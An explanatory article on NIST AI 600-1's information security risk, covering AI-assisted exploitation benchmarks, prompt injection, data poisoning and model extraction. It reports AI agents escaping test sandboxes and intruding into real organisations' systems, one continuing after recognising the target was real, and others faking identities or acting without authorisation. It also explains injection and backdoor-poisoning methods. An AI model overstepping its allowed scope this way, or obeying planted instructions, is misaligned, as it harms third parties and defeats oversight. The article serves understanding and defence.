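# Information security as a generative AI risk in NIST AI 600-1

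## What the profile says about information security

Information security is the ninth of twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or code resembling the material they were trained on. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which writes text. The entry on information security covers both AI-assisted attacks, in which attackers use a generative model to break into other people's systems with less effort, and attacks on AI systems, which target the model, its data or the application around it.

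### Origin and standing

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops standards and measurement methods but does not regulate. Congress called for a voluntary framework on AI risk in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's roadmap for the framework, and NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's context and what could go wrong in it, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. Each function has numbered subcategories. For example, Measure 2.7 covers evaluating a system's security and resilience.

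A profile applies this general scheme to one setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile, applies it to generative AI across all sectors. NIST wrote the profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST released a draft in April 2024, which National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) reported as one of four draft publications at the order's 180-day mark. NIST released the final version on 26 July.

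President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after NIST had done what the order asked, and the profile stayed in place. A copy of NIST's web page from that month, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), still gives the order as part of the reason for the profile. A later copy, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, has an April 2026 announcement at the top and no longer gives that reason. It still includes the profile and describes the AI RMF as voluntary, and it has a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised".

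Part of that revision is political. According to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), an online extract from the AI RMF, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to direct NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics concerns security, so if NIST edits the profile along the same lines, the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts are more likely to be cut than the ninth entry, on information security.

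An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The attorney Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new name but still lists the AI RMF under the old one. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found in December that usage elsewhere in government was mixed.

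### The short definition

NIST defines each of the twelve risks in a sentence or two and then gives each its own section. The definition of information security has two parts.

The half on AI-assisted attack begins with "lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities". This means that known attacks take fewer resources and less skill, so more people can carry them out. NIST names the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as the mechanism. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, such as a program's failure to check the length of its input. An exploit is the working code or method that abuses it. Finding a flaw and writing the exploit are separate jobs, and both have traditionally needed specialists. NIST says automation would make it easier to carry out hacking, malware (software built to do harm), phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords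 or access) and other offensive operations.

The half on attacks on AI systems begins with an "increased attack surface". An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to affect a system. Adding a generative model to a product creates more of these points, including the text users type, the documents the model retrieves, its training data, and the files that hold its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

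NIST describes the possible damage in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the security field's three traditional categories. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and a thief breaches it by copying a model's weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission, and an attacker breaches it by slipping false records into a model's training data. Availability means that a system works when its users need it, and an attacker breaches it by flooding a model with requests that take a lot of computation until it stops answering.

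NIST's short definition covers the availability of the whole system, but the confidentiality and integrity of only its training data, code and model weights. It leaves out a customer's private messages, even though most security staff would call it a breach of confidentiality if an attacker tricked an AI e-mail assistant into forwarding them. The longer text in section 2.9 does cover such a case, so the short definition describes a narrower risk than the full section.

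### Section 2.9, clause by clause

The section begins by describing information security as a mature field with widely accepted practices for attack and defence. NIST says generative AI adds two "primary" risks. Generative AI "could potentially discover or enable" new cybersecurity risks by making attacks easier, and it "expands" the attack surface. The more tentative wording of the first risk suggests that in mid-2024 NIST was surer that people could attack AI systems than that AI systems would much help attackers.

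The profile's next paragraph says that LLMs can already find some vulnerabilities in hardware, software or data and write code to exploit them. It adds that sophisticated attackers might build AI "co-pilots" for several parts of the attack chain, the series of steps from first reconnaissance to final damage. For example, a co-pilot could advise on how to avoid detection or how to escalate privileges, which means turning limited access to a machine into fuller control of it. In both examples, a human still carries out the attack with the model's advice.

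NIST then turns to protecting generative AI itself. It again lists availability, integrity and confidentiality, but this time qualifies confidentiality with "when applicable". The qualifier makes sense because some developers publish their models' weights, which are then no longer confidential. The possible points of attack include data inputs, processing, training and the environment in which the model runs. NIST says conventional practices "may need to adapt or evolve" but doesn't describe how.

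The most detailed passage is on prompt injection, which is input that makes a model behave in ways its operator did not intend. An attacker can inject malicious text directly by typing it into the system, or indirectly, without using the system, by planting it in data the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an incoming message. When the model reads that data for another user, it may treat the planted text as an instruction. NIST reports that researchers had already used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on a remote machine, and it warns of harm to "interconnected systems". In the section on dangerous content, NIST defines the related term jailbreaking as manipulating prompts to get round a model's output controls, and notes its relevance to information security.

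One sentence in the same passage covers what specialists call model extraction, which is learning a model's hidden parameters or design by querying it. NIST does not use the term here and says only that "merely querying" a closed commercial model can reveal undisclosed information about it. The section ends with data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with a training dataset to change what the model later does.

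Section 2.9 does not use the word "agent", and comes closest to the subject in its warning about interconnected systems. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. Agents make both risks in the definition more serious. An attacker can use an agent to carry out steps that a co-pilot would only advise on, and an attacker who injects instructions into a defender's agent can do more with it than with a co-pilot.

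NIST elsewhere defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. Section 2.9 gives no figure for either and does not rank the two risks. A footnote classifies the whole entry under human misuse.

### The evidence rule

The gap around agents is related to the scope NIST set for the whole profile. The document covers risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when NIST wrote it, and leaves out speculative risks that might arise in more advanced future systems. NIST says later updates may add risks or further detail.

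Such a rule is reasonable, because a company cannot test for a danger that nobody has observed, and a voluntary guide that dwelt on hypothetical dangers would probably lose the readers it needs. But the rule also makes the profile date quickly in areas where capabilities change fast, such as offensive cyber skill. NIST also applied the rule loosely. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons opens with "In the future" and cites research that found minimal help from the LLMs of the time, and the sentence on security co-pilots is also a forecast. NIST seems to have used the rule more to choose which risks to include than to decide what to write about each one.

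Section 2.9 links to eleven sources: three research papers, two write-ups of hands-on security research (including proofs of concept), four articles by technology or security vendors, one magazine article, and NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy in November, with a focus on agents.

About three of the eleven links bear on AI-assisted attack: one paper, one piece of hands-on research and one vendor article. The other eight concern attacks on AI systems. Counting links is a crude measure, since one good experiment can outweigh several vendor articles, but the count fits the difference in verbs. NIST had a thin and recent record to cite on AI-assisted attack, while it could point to working demonstrations and an established research literature on attacks on AI systems.

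### The suggested actions

Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, which are numbered recommendations in tables under the AI RMF's subcategories. The identifier MS-2.7-007, for example, means the seventh action under Measure 2.7. The other prefixes are GV for Govern, MP for Map and MG for Manage. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. Not every action suits every organisation, and NIST leaves the choice to the reader. A firm that builds models will need some actions that a firm renting one can skip.

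Of the 212 actions, 51 have the Information Security tag, a little under a quarter.

| AI RMF function | Suggested actions | With the Information Security tag |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 16 |
| Map | 39 | 6 |
| Measure | 72 | 19 |
| Manage | 43 | 10 |
| Total | 212 | 51 |

Many of the 51 actions are routine corporate practices, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, writing security requirements into contracts and rehearsing incident plans with suppliers. Several concern stopping an AI system. Under GV-1.3-007, an organisation plans how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and under MG-2.4-004, it sets and reviews the criteria for switching one off. Only four of the 51 explicitly mention AI-assisted attack. Another, MG-4.1-002, covers monitoring for "cyber" risks after deployment, which could refer to either side of the definition.

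Under GV-1.3-003, one of the four, an organisation should have a test plan and a response policy before it develops highly capable models, so that it can check periodically for misuse of CBRN or offensive cyber capabilities. The timing is sensible, because a developer that waits until it finds a dangerous capability will write its response policy under commercial pressure. However, NIST does not define "highly capable". The test is also oddly worded, because it asks whether "the model may misuse" these capabilities, while the wrongdoer throughout section 2.9 is a human attacker.

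MS-2.6-006 applies to systems closer to release. Organisations verify that a system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious or illegal use, with cyberattacks among the examples. Proper handling is hard to judge because a network administrator testing the company's own defences and a criminal planning an intrusion may send the same query, and NIST offers no way to tell them apart.

The broadest action on attacks against AI systems is MS-2.7-001, under which organisations use established security measures to assess a long list of threats. Some are decades old, such as eavesdropping and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts traffic between two parties. Others are specific to AI, such as extraction and the theft or exposure of model weights. The list also includes "autonomous agents", between reverse engineering and model theft, without explanation. This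 is the only mention of AI agents in the 212 actions.

MS-2.7-007 comes closest to section 2.9 as a whole. It is a recommendation for red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it in a controlled exercise, and it covers three groups of threats:

- abuse of the system to attack others, for example by generating malicious code or more convincing phishing messages;
- attacks specific to generative AI, with prompt injection as the example;
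- older attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning, model extraction, membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) and sponge examples (inputs designed to use up computing resources).

No other suggested action mentions prompt injection, so the attack that NIST discusses at greatest length in section 2.9 appears only once in the tables, as a bracketed example in a recommendation to test for it. NIST recommends no defence against it, such as keeping retrieved text separate from instructions, limiting what an LLM-based application may do after reading untrusted material, or requiring human approval for risky steps. The closest suggested action is MG-3.1-001, which lists input and output filtering among the controls for third-party AI, but it does not mention injection and lacks the Information Security tag.

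The profile relies heavily on testing, although NIST acknowledges in an appendix that current pre-deployment testing may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real conditions of use. NIST also says that the quality of red-teaming depends on the team's background and expertise, and that the results need further analysis before anyone bases decisions on them. A clean result under MS-2.7-007 is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from prompt injection.

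Data poisoning appears again in MG-3.1-002, an action on testing the value chain, meaning the outside suppliers of data, models and software. The action also covers malware, hardware flaws, labour practices, privacy compliance and "geopolitical alignment". Each needs a different method, and few teams could test them all. NIST also notes in its value chain section that training data may be too large for humans to vet, which would rule out the most obvious way to look for poisoned records.

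The tags are an unreliable guide to which actions concern information security. MS-1.1-005 covers new methods for measuring risks, including offensive cyber, but has no Information Security tag, while MG-2.2-004, on correcting representational bias in generated content, has one. MS-2.10-001 recommends red-teaming for model extraction and membership inference, but it has neither the Information Security tag nor the Data Privacy tag, even though it is in the privacy subcategory. GV-6.2-005 covers keeping spare copies of model weights, which is a matter of availability, but is tagged only for harmful bias. An organisation that filtered the tables by tag would miss relevant actions and pick up some that have little to do with security, so the figure of 51 is best read as a count of labels.

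The choice of actions reflects NIST's consultation with a public working group, which covered governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST says the suggested actions primarily address these themes. Content provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, matters for deepfakes and much less for intrusions. Even so, eight of the 51 security actions refer to provenance, and Measure 2.7, the subcategory for security and resilience, includes a survey of user satisfaction with AI-generated content (MS-2.7-003, which does not carry the information security tag). Eleven of the 51 refer to incidents.

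Secure design was not among the four themes, which partly explains why the tables cover policy, testing and reporting more fully than how to build a system that resists attack. In the appendix, for example, NIST notes that content reaching LLMs through plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other services, often comes with "inconsistent or insufficient access control". An indirect prompt injection can exploit this design flaw, but NIST raises it under incident disclosure and recommends documentation and review as the remedy.

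## How generative AI helps attackers

NIST's definition of information security begins with "lowered barriers", which covers two effects. Generative AI may let people with little training carry out attacks that used to be beyond them, and it may let experts work faster and against more targets. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), the security researcher Nadya Bliss says of the first effect that until recently "you had to be a pretty sophisticated attacker to launch a sophisticated attack". DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), published five months before the profile, also treats less skilled attackers separately from sophisticated ones.

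Generative AI is likely to help expert attackers before it helps novices. An expert can finish a half-working exploit by hand, and so may gain from a model that fails most of the time, while a novice can't spot or repair mistakes and needs the model to get the whole attack right. A test that counts only completed attacks will therefore miss some of the help that experts get.

### What AI adds at each stage

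An attack usually starts with a flaw. Specialists find flaws by reading code or by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes). A language model can do some of the reading. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the team behind cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, found and fixed more vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026 than in either of the two previous years. AI flagged over 100 bugs in code that human reviewers and conventional analysers had already checked. Nicholas Carlini, an expert research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system using an older model and a fairly simple prompt that a novice could copy.

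Newer models also seem to find far more vulnerabilities. According to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 in Firefox, while earlier testing with a Claude Opus model had found 22. Fourteen of the 22 were high-severity. Nobody disclosed the severity of the 271, so the totals are weak evidence of how many an attacker could use.

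The next stage is building the exploit. Taking control of a program is much harder than making it crash, because the attacker must work out how the program arranges its memory and get round the defences that protect it. Models were weak at this until 2026, and most of the new measurements cover this stage.

Attackers first took up language models for delivery, by phishing or malware. A model can write fluent, personal messages in many languages at very little cost, which helps both novices who write badly and gangs that want to send many messages. In an earlier study, the security company Forescout found that most reports of attackers using language models involved phishing, influence operations, routine malware components and other tasks "where language matters more than code". It found no clear evidence at the time that real attackers were reliably using models to discover and exploit new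 flaws. Such reports show what attackers use AI for, but they don't measure how many more victims attackers reach as a result.

Once inside a network, an attacker looks for passwords, other machines and greater privileges. This takes many small decisions, each depending on the last, so an agent can help more than a chatbot. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* concludes from the consultancy's tests that a leading model can now carry out a whole attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells cyber services to the US government and urges it to seek "cyber overmatch". Even so, the paper is right that the risk depends on the whole system, including the tools a model has and how much it can do without approval, so testing the model alone understates the danger.

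### The sources behind NIST's claim

In July 2024, NIST wrote that language models were "already able to discover some vulnerabilities" and write code to exploit them. It cited three sources on AI-assisted attacks, only one of which contains test results.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before training and releasing them further. It reports no hacking tests of its own. Its table of nine capabilities has a column headed "Could include", where the cyber-offence entry describes a model that can "discover vulnerabilities in systems (hardware, software, data)" and write code to exploit them. NIST's sentence uses nearly the same words, including the list in brackets. NIST seems to have taken a description of what evaluators should look for and presented it as something models could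 already do. The closest the paper comes to evidence is a remark that OpenAI and outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cybersecurity tasks, and it gives no results.

The test results come from Project Naptime, described in June 2024 by Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. They started from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests whose developers at Meta had concluded that language models were poor at exploiting software flaws and unlikely to disrupt that work soon. Glazunov and Brand thought the test format was unrealistically hard. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single string that would break it, without being able to reason first or try anything out.

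Naptime gave the models room to reason and the tools a human researcher would use: a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. A program automatically checked whether an attempt had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and a model could make up to 20 separate attempts.

On the buffer overflow tests, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, which required only a crash, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Some of the improvement came from extra attempts. With 20 attempts and no tools, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20 on buffer overflows and 0.42 on memory corruption. But a single attempt with tools scored 0.71 on buffer overflows, so tools and reasoning made most of the difference there. The memory corruption gain is less impressive because many of those tests had an accidental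 shortcut. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the best score fell to 0.58.

They called the models' vulnerability research "admittedly rather basic" and noted that every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of a security researcher's job is deciding where to look. They thought the tools would have to improve substantially before they mattered to researchers' daily work.

The third source is an article by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, about how attackers will use AI. Because the article is a forecast, it can support NIST's sentence about future "co-pilots" but not claims about what models could already do.

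NIST's claim was therefore defensible in a narrow sense, because a mid-2024 model with good tools could find and exploit planted flaws in small test programs. Naptime offered no evidence about hardware, or that a model could find new flaws in large, real software. Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024) reported in April that researchers at the University of Illinois had found that GPT-4 could write scripts to exploit known vulnerabilities using public information. That study is not among NIST's three sources, although it would have supported the exploitation half of NIST's claim better than any of them.

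### What later tests measured

By May 2026 the tests used real software. *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities that developers had since patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had to use these to build an exploit that ran unauthorised code and retrieved a secret string. A second AI system checked that the agent had used the intended flaw. The benchmark therefore tests the ability to build exploits but not to find flaws.

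In the main test, agents had two hours per task. The researchers switched off standard defences in the target software. They also switched off the filters that normally block requests for exploits, through the AI developers' programmes for approved security research. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, built working exploits for 157 tasks, or 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120, or 13%.

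| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Ran unauthorised code through any flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

The last column covers only reruns of the tasks in the first column. Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, including more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's. But the results under the two-hour limit understate what the best model could do, because Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end of six-hour attempts. The benchmark leaves out Windows and phones, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

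The results bear on both meanings of "lowered barriers". No human helped the agents during a run, so the person who started a successful run needed little exploitation skill. Novices would still need access to a model without working filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. For experts, the cost matters more. GPT-5.5 averaged about $35 a task, or roughly $260 per working exploit with failures included. *ExploitGym* also raises the possibility that skilled attackers could complete the agents' unfinished exploits, which the success counts leave out.

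The same month, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which covered ExploitGym and two other tests. In ExploitBench, which has 41 patched V8 flaws, models received both the vulnerable software and the patch. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so on any of them in the same set-up. Another test used 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, for a notional $35 million.

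Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and a company can benefit if its model looks powerful. Cheng and colleagues describe the ExploitGym prompts as identical for all models, but according to the benchmark's paper, Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore uncertain. The jump from earlier models is harder to dismiss, since models from two competing companies showed it on a test that academics designed. By July both companies were testing newer models, so the May scores are already out of date.

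It is hard to measure how much more dangerous generative AI makes attackers. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), there are no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating AI cyber capabilities or tracking how they change. Better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that risk also depends on whether attackers can use a capability under real conditions and on how much harm follows, which capability scores don't measure.

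### A documented espionage campaign

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a real-world case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and it judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group got into a small number of the organisations. Its operators had split the work into harmless-looking pieces and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

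Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at a few important decisions. The model sometimes produced false results, such as credentials that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output. An experienced team can do that, but a novice might not notice the errors. The case is good evidence that AI lets skilled attackers pursue more targets at once, but weaker evidence that it enables beginners to carry out espionage. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it did not name the victims.

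### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can also use the same abilities. The cURL team fixed the flaws it found. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI says that capable models could help security teams find weaknesses first and repair them "at machine speed". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged in September that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned that this might not last.

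Defenders may eventually be able to rule out some kinds of flaws entirely instead of finding them one at a time. The National Academies include formal verification in the stronger defence that AI could make possible over time. Formal verification produces a machine-checkable proof that a certain kind of failure cannot occur under stated conditions. Such proofs have traditionally taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Each proof also covers only the failures and conditions it specifies. For example, a proof that rules out memory errors on inputs up to a set size would not rule them out on longer inputs.

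But finding a flaw does not fix it. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out that defenders also have to get the repair onto every affected system and device, which is hard in practice. A hospital can't risk a patch that may break its equipment, while an attacker can try an exploit that may fail. The executive summary of *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* argues more broadly that AI readily speeds up finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people, but that much of defence involves coordinating teams and carefully changing complicated systems. It therefore predicts that attackers will gain more in the near term.

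Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because a patch shows where the flaw was and anyone who hasn't installed it remains exposed. The models in ExploitBench had both the vulnerable software and the fix, much as an attacker does on the day a patch comes out. If a model can use them to produce an exploit within hours, an organisation that takes weeks to update could be attacked before it installs the patch. Aspen Digital argues that the old routine of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months no longer works. It cites a June 2026 call by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, for executives to act within months.

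Expert opinion fits this split between the short and long run. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten respondents thought AI would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about, while 57% said it was helping attackers more in the near term. The National Academies also see a possible long-run advantage for defenders, who can see far more of their own systems than an intruder can and could check them continuously. That advantage depends on organisations making the investment. Many still have weak passwords and unprotected services, and proofs about a program's code will not fix those problems.

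### Intrusions without a malicious user

In the incidents of summer 2026, the intruders were AI models rather than novice or expert human attackers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the test was ExploitGym, run with the usual safeguards off. Wang and colleagues had already seen agents give up on the flaw they were given and search for others within the test, but in this case the models searched outside it.

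The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. They got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

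The models behaved differently when signs appeared that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning but carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 decided it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped its attack. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The false prompt supports that reading for most runs, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued despite signs that its target was real.

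More cases followed within days. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online.

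In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, people had asked for an attack, but not on these victims, and nobody involved meant harm. NIST's definition doesn't clearly cover this, since no attacker was misusing the models and the AI systems were not the target. The closest fit is suggested action GV-1.3-003, which is worded as if the model itself could be the wrongdoer. But it does not mention containing the model during a test, and these intrusions began during tests.

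## How generative AI systems are attacked

The other half of NIST's definition concerns attacks on AI systems. Prompt injection and model extraction happen while a system is in use, and data poisoning happens during training.

### Prompt injection

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A spreadsheet, for example, doesn't run a list of addresses as commands. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text. Developers can label each part by source and train the model to give some sources more weight, but this training doesn't always work. An outsider who gets text into the stream may therefore be able to give the model instructions.

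Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of soup recipes. The page's owner has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI model that reads the page to end with a joke about turnips. The application downloads the page, strips out the colours and pastes the text after the user's request. The model's input now contains two requests, and only its training leads it to favour the user's. If the model follows both, the user gets a summary with a turnip joke. This does no harm, because the assistant can only write. If it could also read and send e-mail, the page's owner could have used the hidden line to ask it to forward the user's messages.

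In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack as indirect prompt injection. They tried it on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Invisible text on the page could redirect it. In one test, the planted text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's job, learned the name and offered a link that would have passed it to the attacker. In a mock e-mail program, a malicious message got the model to send copies of the message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm does. These were hand-picked demonstrations, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

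NIST's example of data theft is a proof of concept in *Bing Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. Bing Chat could include an image in an answer by writing out the image's web address, which the user's browser then fetched automatically. Instructions planted on a web page made it write an address on the attacker's server, with a summary of the conversation and any passwords on the page added to the end. The browser's request for the image therefore sent the data to the attacker. Embrace The Red reported the flaw in April 2023, and Microsoft fixed it by June, at least partly by allowing images from only a few trusted addresses. The fix blocked the leak, but attackers could still inject instructions.

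Other developers made the same mistake. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists earlier cases in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q, among others. Checkmarx, a security company, later found the flaw in Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini.

NIST's example of running code on a remote machine comes from NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, which describes flaws in three plug-ins for LangChain, a library for building LLM applications. One plug-in answered maths questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. NVIDIA's testers typed in code and told the model to repeat it exactly, which it did, and the plug-in ran the code. The other two plug-ins let an attacker send web requests and database commands. NIST presents the case as indirect injection, but it was direct, because the testers typed their text straight into the system. The attack also depended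 on an ordinary design error, since the plug-in ran whatever the model wrote. In later advice, NVIDIA still lists running model-written code among the most serious and recurring problems its testers find.

### How often injections succeed

Meta's test suite *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), whose exploitation tests Project Naptime reworked, also tested models against prompt injection. Each test gave a model a standing instruction, such as keeping a password secret, followed by an input designed to make the model break that instruction. A second model judged whether the attack had worked. Between 26% and 41% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The tests covered 15 techniques but left out attacks that develop over several messages or use automated optimisation, so a persistent attacker would probably have done better.

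More recently, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) described a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make an agent sorting e-mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

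These rates are much lower than those in CyberSecEval 2, but the tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress. A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack.

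Real incidents are harder to count. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that the security non-profit OWASP still ranked prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the same month that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

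### Data poisoning

An injected instruction usually stops working once the planted text is no longer in the model's input. Data poisoning plants text in the training data, which changes the model's weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the altered version. Deleting the planted text afterwards does not undo the change. The attacker may also build in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

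NIST cited its own taxonomy of attacks and an explainer from the security vendor CrowdStrike. Neither could show how much data an attacker would need to plant in a large model's training set. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an impractical amount of text as training sets grow.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), using proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The researchers wanted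 the finished model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

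The result makes poisoning look much more practical, since anyone can publish 250 web pages, though the attacker would still have to get them into a developer's training set. But the largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The researchers did not test whether more complicated backdoors need more documents, or whether the backdoors in their 72 models would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

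### Model extraction

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary paid access to learn the sizes of several OpenAI models and copy part of two of them. NIST bases its sentence about what "merely querying" a closed model can reveal on this paper.

The attack uses the last step of a language model's calculation. The model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, *v*, whose length is the model's hidden width. It then multiplies *v* by a fixed table of weights, the matrix *W*, to get the scores *z = Wv*, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A model may have 100,000 possible tokens but a hidden width of only a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary independently.

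For example, in a model with four tokens and a hidden width of two, *W* could turn *v* = (*a*, *b*) into the scores *a*, *b*, *a + b* and *a − b*.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

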